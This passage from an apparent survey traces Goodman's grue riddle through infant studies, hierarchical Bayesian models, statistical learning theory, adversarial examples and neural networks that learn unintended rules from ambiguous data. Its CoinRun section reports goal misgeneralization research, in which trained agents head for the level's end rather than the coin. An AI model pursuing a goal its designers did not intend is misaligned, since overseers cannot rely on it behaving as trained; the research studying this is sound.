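In the main condition, 24 infants looked for an average of 14.3 seconds at the mismatched pair and 11.3 seconds at the two stars. Another 24 infants saw the same final displays, but the odd object visibly came from the first box, where it belonged. They looked about equally long at both outcomes, so variety alone did not explain the first group's longer looking. For 40 more infants, the researchers filled each box with objects of the same colour but different shapes. These infants looked longer when the last two objects differed in colour (an average of 11.4 seconds against 8.7), and the effect again disappeared when the odd object came from the box where it belonged.

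Dewar and Xu showed 24 infants draws from the fourth box only, to check whether infants expect any box to be uniform even without seeing what the others contain. These infants did not look longer at mismatched pairs. For shape, their behaviour differed clearly from that of the infants who had seen the other boxes. For colour, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant, so the evidence that infants learned the rule from the first three boxes is stronger for shape.

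The experiment also bears on grue-like hypotheses, although Dewar and Xu did not design it to test them. The first three boxes fit the hypothesis that every box is uniform in shape, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that the first three are uniform and all later ones are mixed. Infants who had projected the second hypothesis should not have found the mismatched pair surprising. So infants prefer some ways of continuing a pattern to others before they can have learned much from how people use words. This supports Fodor's view that an ordering comes before language, though nine months of experience could have contributed to it. But the infants picked up uniformity of shape or of colour depending on what they saw, so a fixed ranking of the two cannot explain their expectations.

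### A model that learns overhypotheses

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) showed how a learner could form a belief about bags in general from a few bags. The method is *hierarchical* because it assigns probabilities to hypotheses at several levels, and it updates them all by Bayes' rule.

Suppose all marbles are black or white. The lowest level of the model contains hypotheses about the mixture of colours in each bag. The next level describes the whole stack with two numbers, where β is the share of black marbles across all the bags and α measures how mixed individual bags tend to be. If α is close to 0, nearly every bag holds a single colour. If α is large, nearly every bag has the same mixture as the stack. The modellers choose the top level, which is a fixed prior for α and β.

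If α and β were known, and *n* marbles drawn from a new bag included *b* black ones, the probability that the next marble is black would be

$$\frac{b+\alpha\beta}{n+\alpha}$$

This has the same form as Carnap's formula $(s_1+w)/(s+k)$, but the learner estimates α and β from other bags instead of deriving them from a language.

As a simplified example, let β be 1/2, and suppose α is either 0.1 (bags are nearly uniform) or 10 (bags are mixed), with equal prior probability. Someone draws two marbles from each of ten bags.

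1. If α is 0.1, the second marble matches the first with probability $(1+0.05)/(1+0.1)$, or about 0.95. If α is 10, the probability is $(1+5)/(1+10)$, or about 0.55.
2. Each matching pair therefore favours "nearly uniform" by a factor of 1.75, and ten matching pairs favour it by a factor of about 270.
3. Each mismatched pair favours "mixed" by a factor of 10.

The learner then draws one black marble from an eleventh bag and predicts the next:

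| Pairs drawn from the first ten bags | Probability that the next marble is black |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.75 |
| Ten matching | 0.95 |
| Five matching, five mismatched | 0.55 |

These are the effects that Goodman attributed to positive and negative overhypotheses, and the model quantifies them. After seeing twenty bags that are each all black or all white, a learner in the full model who draws one black marble from a new bag expects about 99% of that bag to be black. A learner with fixed values of α and β would still expect 75%, because it would learn nothing from the other bags.

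Adults reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. The model of Kemp and colleagues reproduces this pattern. However, the modellers had to give it invented data about twenty other tribes to stand in for the participants' prior beliefs, so the agreement shows only that such learning could explain the answers.

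The model also predicts shape matches for both trained and new names when applied to the objects from the training study by Smith and colleagues. It helps explain why two objects per name were enough. If a learner can see only 64 marbles, drawing two from each of 32 uniform bags gives the best evidence that bags in general are uniform. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals more about those bags but less about others, and drawing one from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about whether bags are mixed. The model wrongly predicts that the children who heard no names would also learn the shape bias. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realized that each pair of objects belonged to one category.

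This model's designers still have to specify what counts as a colour. Bags that are all white or all black support "every bag is uniform in colour", but they also support "every bag is all white or all black". If a new bag yields a green marble, the first hypothesis predicts that the rest will be green, and the second makes no prediction about the rest. The model can predict more green marbles because its designers listed the possible colours, shapes and textures in advance, including some absent from the training data.

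The model could have used "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue". Suppose that the marbles are green or blue and that *t* falls just after the first draw from a new bag. Every bag that was uniform in colour before *t* was also uniform in terms of grue and bleen, so the counts and the estimate of α are the same. If the first marble is green, a learner who uses "green" and "blue" expects the next one to be green, while a learner who uses "grue" and "bleen" is equally confident that it will be blue. The model explains how people could learn that bags are uniform, but not why they classify marbles by colour.

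Kemp and colleagues accept this limit, writing that "any account of induction must rely on some initial knowledge." They hope to make the top level simple enough that it could plausibly be inborn. Xu, Dewar and Perfors (2009), in *Induction, overhypotheses, and the shape bias*, call this kind of view "rational constructivism" and offer it as an alternative to both the view that the biases are inborn and the view that they come from experience alone. On this view, learning needs a prior ordering, as Fodor argued, but adults need not use the ordering they were born with, as Putnam argued.

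### Inferring basic concepts from errors

If learners prefer hypotheses that are short in some internal language, researchers should be able to infer from their mistakes which concepts are basic in that language. For example, the rule "red or square, but not both" is shorter in a language with a single word for "one or the other but not both" than in a language with only "and", "or" and "not". Learners whose internal language has such a word should therefore master the rule sooner.

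Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, applied this idea to adults who learned rules from examples. (This Goodman is Noah, a psychologist.) For each of many candidate languages, they calculated how quickly a Bayesian learner using it would master the rules, then compared the results with people's learning curves. The languages that fitted best had a varied set of logical words rather than the smallest set that could define all the others. They also had words for "all" and "some" that applied to objects but not to properties. Piantadosi (2019) described the broader theory as holding that the basic concepts and means of inference are innate, and that experience leads people to build more specific ideas from them.

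The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is stated in, so measuring what people find easy gives evidence about the language they think in. But experimenters can only use this method to compare languages that somebody has proposed, and they chose the features of the objects themselves.

An older experiment, by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins in 1961, used categories closer to "grue". They taught adults to sort objects that varied in shape, colour and size. People quickly learned categories that depended on one feature, such as "black". They took longer to learn categories like "black triangles and white squares", which combine two features as "grue" combines colour with the date of examination. For someone whose basic concepts included "grue" and the date, "green" would be the complicated category, so results like these suggest that people do not think in such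 terms. But the experimenters taught participants by correcting their answers, so the experiment measured which categories are hard to learn, not which ones people project when their data fit more than one.

An experimenter could test projection by setting *t* halfway through the session and recording what people predict just before it. But speakers of a language with "grue" as a basic word and a *t* still in the future would have made the same errors as English speakers in every experiment run so far. Even proof of an inborn preference for green would only help explain how "green" became entrenched, not why emeralds first examined after *t* should be green.

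## 1980 onward: learning programs and the choice of features

A learning program works out a rule from examples, called its *training data*, so nobody has to write the rule. Each example lists some *features* of a case, such as the darkness of each dot in a scanned letter, and a *label*, which is the answer the program should learn to give, such as "Q". The program *generalizes* if its rule also gives the right answers for cases outside the training data. Many rules fit any set of training data, so programmers face Goodman's riddle as a practical problem.

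### Mitchell's argument

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program cannot generalize if fitting the training data is its only standard. A table with four kinds of stone shows why. Each stone is an emerald or a sapphire, and somebody either has or has not examined it before *t*. The program has to predict whether a stone is green or blue, and its training data contain only stones examined before *t*. Four rules fit these data:

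| Kind of stone | Training label | Ordinary rule | Grue rule | Later stones all green | Later stones all blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald, examined before *t* | green | green | green | green | green |
| Sapphire, examined before *t* | blue | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Emerald, not examined before *t* | none | green | blue | green | blue |
| Sapphire, not examined before *t* | none | blue | green | green | blue |

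The grue rule is that emeralds are grue and sapphires are bleen. Suppose the program keeps every rule that fits the data and predicts whichever color most of them predict. For the later emeralds, two rules predict green and two predict blue, and the later sapphires also produce a tie. The vote always ties because for every rule that fits the data and predicts green for an unseen kind of stone, there is another that differs only in predicting blue for it.

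However many kinds of case a program has seen, the rules that fit them are evenly split on each kind it has not seen. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of case. After the program has seen 1,000 of them, nearly 17 million rules still fit, and for each of the remaining 24 kinds, half of these rules classify it as positive and half as negative. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem relies on the same sort of counting.

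Mitchell concluded that a program needs a *bias*, by which he meant any basis, apart from fit with the training data, for preferring one rule to another. He thought a bias could reasonably come from knowledge of the subject, for example, or from a preference for simple rules. Programmers now call this *inductive bias*, and the term does not imply unfairness.

One way to supply a bias is to leave out a feature, such as the date. If the program records only whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire, it cannot treat later emeralds differently from earlier ones, so it can learn only the ordinary rule that all emeralds are green. But the programmer also chooses the labels, and could correctly label the same emeralds "grue" and the same sapphires "bleen". The program would then learn that all emeralds are grue and predict that later ones are blue. Leaving out the date therefore excludes the grue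 rule only if the programmer already describes colours as green and blue.

Some later programs change their bias when it works badly. Somebody still has to supply a further bias, either an order in which to try the alternatives or a test for choosing among them.

### Restricting the class of rules

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the electrical engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni presented this problem to philosophers in their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*. They drew on statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. In a symposium on the book, published in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), they explain that the simplest method is to choose, from a fixed class of rules, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. This works only if the class leaves out a great many rules.

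Vapnik and Chervonenkis found an exact measure of how restricted the class of rules has to be. A class *shatters* a set of cases if, however one labels those cases, some rule in the class fits. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class of all possible rules for the table has a VC dimension of 4, because it can fit any labelling of the four kinds of stone. The class of rules that use only the type of gem has a VC dimension of 2, because each of its rules must give both kinds of emerald the same colour. If the VC dimension is finite, one can calculate how many examples make it very probable that the chosen rule is almost as accurate as the best in the class. If it is infinite, no number of examples can guarantee this.

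VC dimension improves on counting adjustable parameters. The curves $y = a \sin bx$ have only two parameters, but their VC dimension is infinite. Strevens points out in the symposium that they can fit almost any set of points if the waves are narrow enough.

In a review also titled *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) explain that Harman and Kulkarni offer two interpretations of projectibility. On one, the projectible hypotheses are those in the chosen class, and the program selects only from these. On the other, the program selects from a much wider range of rules, arranged in a series of classes with increasing VC dimension, and balances how well a rule fits the data against how late it comes in the series. "All emeralds are grue" could then be a conclusion, but it would need more evidence than "all emeralds are green".

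However, VC dimension cannot explain why the green hypothesis should come first. Exchanging green and blue in every prediction about stones not examined before *t* turns any class of colour-predicting rules into a class with the same VC dimension. If the original class can fit every labelling of some set of stones, so can the new one, because the exchange only rearranges the possible labellings. For example, rules that use the type of gem to predict "green" or "blue" have a VC dimension of 2, and so do rules that use it to predict "grue" or "bleen".

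The theory offers users of both classes the same guarantee, although they make opposite predictions about later emeralds. There is no contradiction, because the guarantee assumes that the training data and the new cases come from the same source, with the same probabilities. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a simpler theorem, which Leslie Valiant proved in 1984, that shows how much depends on this assumption. If the true rule is among the $|H|$ rules in a finite class, then

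$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every rule in the class that fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. There are 16 possible rules for the four kinds of stone, including the grue rule. For an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives 58 stones.

But the theorem requires the 58 stones to be a random sample of all the stones the program will face, including those that nobody examines before *t*. Such a sample would probably include some later stones, and their colours would refute either the ordinary rule or the grue rule. If later stones are so rare that none turns up, a rule can be wrong about all of them and still be 90% accurate. The theorem does not apply when, as in Goodman's riddle, all the examples come from before *t* and the predictions are about later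 stones.

Glenn Shafer, a statistician in the Abstracta symposium, doubted that the assumption often holds. He recalled that Leibniz had objected in 1703 to predicting deaths from past records, because new diseases can appear. Shafer added that prediction methods can still work when the mixture of cases changes, if the relation between the features and the label stays the same. This is true, but applying it to emeralds requires knowing whether being an emerald will keep the same relation to being green or to being grue.

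A relation can also fail because somebody changes one of the things it relates. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a rule that accurately predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule would wrongly predict less lung cancer if the government had everyone's clothes washed.

Shafer considered the choice of features the central question in statistical prediction, and he wished Harman and Kulkarni's book had said more about how people make it. They replied that the choice is crucial but "much more an art than a science". They added that they had meant only to report what one can prove about induction without relying on experience, not to offer a complete theory of it. One can prove that a learner must exclude or penalize many rules, and how severely. This makes Mitchell's point more precise, but one must still choose a class of rules, and that choice raises Goodman's riddle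 again.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, say that learning theory answers Goodman by assuming Occam's razor. Learning theory does rely on an assumption, but Valiant's theorem requires only that the class of rules be small, not that the rules be simple. A class of four rules about grue and bleen meets that requirement as well as a class of four rules about green and blue.

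### What computational complexity adds

Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks how the length of a hypothesis grows as learning problems become larger. The choice between "green" and "grue" as basic words matters less as the problems grow, as the invariance theorem for programming languages suggests, so Aaronson calls grue a "small-*n* effect". Differences in expressive power matter more, because a language without words such as "all" and "some" can make some descriptions exponentially longer, whatever its colour words.

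However, Aaronson accepts that the choice of vocabulary could matter for a problem as small as predicting the colour of emeralds. He compares "grue" to a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function $F(x,y) = 17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$. Most programmers would either change languages or use $F$ to define multiplication and then forget about $F$. Aaronson thinks it is a real problem why multiplication and "green" go with "the grain of the world" while $F$ and "grue" go against it, but he regards this as a problem about the world, which no analysis of language can be expected to solve.

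Complexity theory reveals another limit on induction. Even with a suitable class of rules and plenty of data, finding a rule that fits may take impossibly long. If the usual assumptions behind cryptography are correct, some rules have short descriptions but no practical program could learn them from examples. Bayesians writing about the riddle usually ignore this limit because they assume a person can compare all the hypotheses at once.

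### Features that people cannot see

In the examples so far, a programmer chose the features, but neural networks develop many of their own. A neural network is a program with many numerical settings, which training adjusts little by little to reduce the program's errors. An image network combines the pixels of a picture in successive layers, and no programmer specifies which combinations to use.

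In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that some of these combinations bear on Goodman's riddle. His evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a network go wrong. In a well-known case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people could see no difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others too, and even led them to the same wrong label. This counted against the usual explanation, that such networks had learned accidental details of their training pictures.

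Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different explanation. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. One version of the experiment went as follows:

1. They assigned a wrong category to every training picture by a fixed scheme, for example "cat" for every dog and "bird" for every cat.
2. They altered each picture, too slightly for people to notice, so that an already trained network would put it in the wrong category.
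3. They labelled the altered pictures with the wrong categories and trained a new network on them alone.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a human observer, the training pictures showed dogs labelled as cats and cats labelled as birds. Someone who learned from them would call the dogs in the test "cats" and get almost everything wrong. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network classified 44% of the test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the assigned categories. The researchers called these patterns *non-robust features*, because they help to predict the label but a small change to the picture can reverse them. When the researchers removed such features from the training pictures in another experiment, the resulting networks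 were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Buckner uses these results to question Quine's appeal to an inborn sense of similarity. The network uses features that this sense does not pick out, yet they support predictions about new pictures. Buckner suggests that science could have started from different predicates, and might predict better if it used some that people cannot grasp. He speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using complicated patterns of this sort that extend along the whole molecule.

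The comparison with "grue" is only partial. Non-robust features have passed tests on new cases, whereas no prediction that distinguishes "grue" from "green" can be tested yet. The experiment therefore does not support grue-like predictions. It does show that a property can be projectible even if people have no word for it, have never projected it and cannot see it. This is a difficulty for a theory that relies on human entrenchment or human similarity alone. But the test pictures came from the same collection as the originals of the training pictures, so the result does not show how far beyond that collection the features can be projected.

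### Artefacts or real properties?

Buckner considers two interpretations of the non-robust features. First, they may be real properties that people lack the senses or the intellect to detect. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to people may look strikingly patterned to them. A biologist who ignored these contrasts would not understand how the birds choose mates. Second, the boundary between human and "alien" features may be less sharp than it seems. Buckner cites a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images, many of which seemed meaningless, and guessed the networks' labels well above chance.

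Alternatively, the features may be artefacts, produced partly by the process used to detect them. A lens flare in a photograph gives information about where the light was, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner reports that while he lived in Germany, he had visual migraines only when he cycled through a certain forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged pattern in his vision predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a property of the forest.

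The example also shows that an artefact can be projectible. The next time Buckner saw the pattern, he could reasonably have concluded that he was in the forest. So a network's successful predictions do not show that its features are natural properties in Lewis's sense. The difference matters when the equipment changes, because a new lens produces different flares from the same lights.

Buckner proposes ways to tell the two apart. One is to check whether networks with different designs and training find the same feature. Another is to intervene on the feature. If changing the pattern in a protein changed its folding as expected, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was not merely an artefact. He warns that the distinction also depends on people's purposes, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

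Later research has made the artefact interpretation more plausible for many non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied something like Buckner's first test and found that these features were much less useful to networks trained without labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers *superposition* as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and small changes to the input can exploit this interference.

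Not all adversarial examples depend on predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained network. The 2019 experiment still shows that some of the alterations contain patterns that generalize to new pictures. But a pattern that helps only networks trained in one way is more like an artifact of the instrument than a real feature that people cannot see.

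## 2018 onward: neural networks that learn different rules from the same data

Nobody can yet check the colour of emeralds first examined after a future *t*, but researchers can test neural networks on smaller puzzles of the same kind. They train a network on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on examples where the rules disagree. Since 2018, researchers have run such tests on networks that learn grammar, sort photographs and play video games. The networks often follow a rule that nobody intended, and copies of one network trained separately on the same data sometimes follow different rules.

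### Two rules for forming questions

To turn "my walrus can giggle" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "does") to the front. At least two rules give this result. The *structure rule* moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the *word-order rule* moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "my walrus that will eat can giggle", the structure rule gives "can my walrus that will eat giggle?", but the word-order rule gives "will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Chomsky argued that children may never hear a question of this kind and still learn the structure rule, so they must have an inborn constraint against rules based on word order.

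In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested whether a network without such a constraint could learn the structure rule. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a 66-word fragment of English. A marker after each sentence showed whether the network had to copy it or turn it into a question. The training data included copying examples for every kind of sentence, but no questions formed from sentences whose subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, like the one about the walrus that will eat.

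The researchers trained 1,200 networks, 100 from different random starting points for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. Five of the designs exactly reproduced over 94% of new sentences of the familiar kinds. On the withheld questions, only one design usually began with the main verb's auxiliary. The same design without *attention*, a mechanism for looking back at earlier words, nearly always began with the first auxiliary. All six designs chose the main verb's auxiliary more often when auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), which gave an extra clue to sentence structure.

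Beginning with the right word is weak evidence for the structure rule, though. In the most successful design, 24% of the outputs put the main verb's auxiliary first but deleted the other auxiliary, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim?" Only 3% moved the main verb's auxiliary and deleted it from the right place. In a 1987 study, children never made the first kind of error. Many rules besides the two in the experiment fit the training data, and these networks seem to have learned some of the others.

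McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a second task, converting past-tense sentences to the present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the subject is "zebra". A rule that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun gives "swim". In the training data, both nouns always required the same verb form.

Some of the networks read a sentence one word at a time and updated a memory after each word. They included simple recurrent networks and a more elaborate design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Tree networks instead combined words into phrases, following a diagram that the researchers supplied. Each figure in the table is the median of 100 networks:

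| Network | Withheld questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary | Verbs that agreed with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network with attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree network with correct diagrams | 99% | 94% |
| Tree network with incorrect diagrams | 5% | 7% |

Only the tree network followed sentence structure on both tasks, and it needed the correct diagrams to do so. The other two designs must therefore have succeeded on questions because of something narrower than a general bias towards structure. Details with no obvious connection to grammar also mattered. Keeping the numbers in one design's memory between −1 and 1 raised its score on questions from 5% to 43%.

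The networks were able to learn either rule. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fit only one of the question rules, both the tree networks and the GRUs learned that rule.

### Training time, objectives and data

Later researchers turned to transformers, the design behind most current language models. Early studies found that transformers followed word order, but *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that those studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levels off. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps, and accuracy on the kinds withheld from training reached an average of about 80% over ten runs, compared with less than 20% in earlier work. Networks of medium depth were the most likely to improve this way, while very shallow and very deep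 ones rarely did.

The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. A language model is trained to predict every word of its training text, including the words of the sentence it must transform, whereas some other methods score only the answer. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives and found that only language modelling consistently led transformers to follow sentence structure. The researchers also switched off parts of the trained networks and found that some parts followed the structure rule and others followed the word-order rule. Both kinds persisted through training, even when the network as a whole mostly followed one rule.

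Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference for structure with a Bayesian version of Occam's razor. They compared grammars built from phrases with grammars that produce a sentence word by word, weighing each grammar's simplicity against its fit with the data. Transformers tended to follow sentence structure when the phrase grammar scored better, and failed to follow it in a case where the word-by-word grammar scored better. This is only a correlation, and a grammar's simplicity depends on the notation used to write it. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, remark that simplicity is always relative to how the learner represents its rules, which is close to Goodman's point about "green" and "grue".

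Examples that are not questions can decide which question rule a network learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the same ambiguous questions in every training set and changed only the sentences the network had to copy. Some of these had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such sentences, none of the 50 runs learned the structure rule. When all the copied sentences had such a clause, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

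A copied sentence is not an instance of either question rule, but it seems to be evidence for an overhypothesis, like the emptied bags in Goodman's marble example, because it indicates what sort of rule the language has. But networks do not always use such evidence from one task when learning another. In the 2020 experiments by McCoy and colleagues, some GRUs learned the question and tense tasks together, with unambiguous examples only for the tense task. They still began just 9% of the withheld questions with the main verb's auxiliary.

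Qin and colleagues found that what the networks learned also depended on how many distinct structures the sentences for copying had. With fewer than five, the networks applied the structure rule only to structures they had seen. This resembles "grue", which also treats the cases examined so far differently from the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy on the withheld questions swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structure rule.

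DuSell and Cotterell changed the network instead of the data. They gave a transformer a *stack*, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out, which helps it keep track of unfinished clauses. On average, it got 32% of the withheld questions entirely right, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary transformer. The average covers only five networks, and their results varied widely. On a version of the tense task, the same design still made the verb agree with the most recent noun slightly more often than with the subject.

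These experiments make it doubtful that a learner needs a built-in ban on word-order rules, but they used artificial sentences. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), networks learned from transcripts of speech to children, and most followed word-order rules.

### Identical training, different rules

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting values and the order of its examples. In the 2020 question experiments, the share of withheld questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across networks of the same design that differed only in their seed. Qin and colleagues found that runs on the same mixed data either never settled or settled at nearly 100% or nearly 0%, so an average over such runs may not match any individual network.

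Random seeds also matter with ordinary data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small added component. On new examples similar to the training ones, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

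The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that expose a shortcut: assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. The copies scored from 0% to 66% on pairs like this, where guessing would give 50%. Some copies therefore relied on the shortcut completely, and even the best avoided it only partly.

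*The MultiBERTs* (2021) extended the comparison to BERT's original training. On examples where such shortcuts fail, networks agreed 88% of the time if they shared their original training and 82% of the time if they didn't. The order of the examples alone can change the outcome. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks learned to tell whether two shapes were the same, and runs differed only in the order of the training pictures. For each of the two most successful set-ups, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the others on new kinds of picture.

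Some differences between runs are a matter of timing. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), networks of one type began to learn a difficult rule after about 2,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the run. Stopping them all at 10,000 steps would have made similar networks look very different. In that experiment, however, the alternative to learning the rule was memorizing the examples, not learning a second rule.

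D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the usual kind but behave differently in practical use. The team found examples in fields including medical imaging and language processing. Models with equal scores can also give different answers on the usual test itself. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a finding that changing the seed alters about 8% of a model's answers on the collection that McCoy, Min and Linzen used.

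### Texture or shape

In ordinary photographs, an animal's outline and the texture of its skin or fur usually indicate the same label. To separate the two, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave that picture a score of 63.9% for "Indian elephant". People mostly labelled the pictures by shape.

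The same design learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet in which artificial styles replaced the original textures. The children in Smith and colleagues' training study had learned in a similar way, from toys with the same name that matched only in shape. The altered pictures made texture a poor guide to the label, so only the shape rule still fitted the data. They did not change how the network chose between two rules that both fit. Longer training and adding a stack are better examples of changing the bias itself, because the questions remained ambiguous.

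### Going right or reaching the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the far left of each level and a coin sits at the far right, with obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward, so a program that learns from rewards can do equally well by heading for the coin or for the right-hand end.

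Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested which of these rules the program had learned by moving the coin to random places. The program often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. Another program, trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralization*.

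*CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition with 100,000 training levels. The trained program got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The trained program did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. It probably did slightly better than the baseline because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels makes the mistake rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a program to learn to find coins anywhere. Its training levels ruled out "go to the far end", but they still fitted the rule "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise go to the far end". The program did not learn this second rule because its inductive bias happened to lead it to the one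 its designers wanted.

### How far the comparison with Goodman goes

Few of these researchers mention Goodman. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues cited Mitchell's argument about bias but not Goodman, and the papers by Murty, Qin, DuSell and their co-authors do not cite him either. Buckner cites him, as do Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

The parallel holds in that the data fit both rules, so something other than fit must lead a network to one of them. But unlike "grue", "first auxiliary" and "right-hand end" are ordinary predicates that people have often used to make predictions, so entrenchment would not help much to choose between the rules. English speakers or the designer of the game also provide an agreed right answer. Above all, experimenters can look at cases where the rules give different answers, measure how often a network follows each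 rule, and then change the design or the training, which nobody can do for emeralds first examined after a future *t*.

The riddle still applies after a network's bias has been measured. A network that has followed the structure rule on 10,000 withheld questions might follow it until *t* and the word-order rule afterwards. Researchers who expect it to keep following the structure rule are projecting its past behaviour in the usual way.

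Aaronson and colleagues treat "grue" as a problem in machine learning. Unlike Goodman, they define it as a change of colour in 2030, but their argument works for either version. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs of cats and dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. The data also fit a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to fail this way, but theorems like Valiant's cannot explain why, because photographs with a yellow pixel come from a different source than the training photographs.

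Their answer is to prefer *sparse* rules, which use few features. Suppose there are *n* features and the true rule uses at most *k* of them. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of examples needed is

$$m \approx \frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon}$$

where *d* is the largest VC dimension of the allowed rules on any *k* features. With this many examples, it is very probable that every rule that uses at most *k* features and fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. This remains true for new cases from a different source, provided that the features that matter to the learned rule or the true rule occur in the same combinations and proportions as before. All other features can change. The rule that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue uses only the type of gem, so new dates do not affect it. The grue rule also uses the date, so the guarantee does not cover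 it after *t*.

As an illustration, Aaronson and colleagues trained simple statistical models on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. A model that used about 100 columns of data was 87.5% accurate on other Californians, and one that used about 700 was 87.6% accurate. On people in Texas, the sparser model was 86.8% accurate and the other 77.3%. The usual test, here accuracy on other Californians, again did not distinguish models that performed quite differently elsewhere. The researchers present the link between sparsity and better performance in Texas as an association, not as a check of the theorem's conditions.

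For emeralds, however, the theorem favours the green rule only if someone has already labelled the stones "green" and "blue". With the labels "grue" and "bleen", the green rule depends on the date instead. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience always comes divided into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, which holds however the axes are rotated. That version does not remove the dependence on labels, because exchanging green and blue after *t* is not a rotation.

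## 2020 onward: what pretrained language models generalize from new training data

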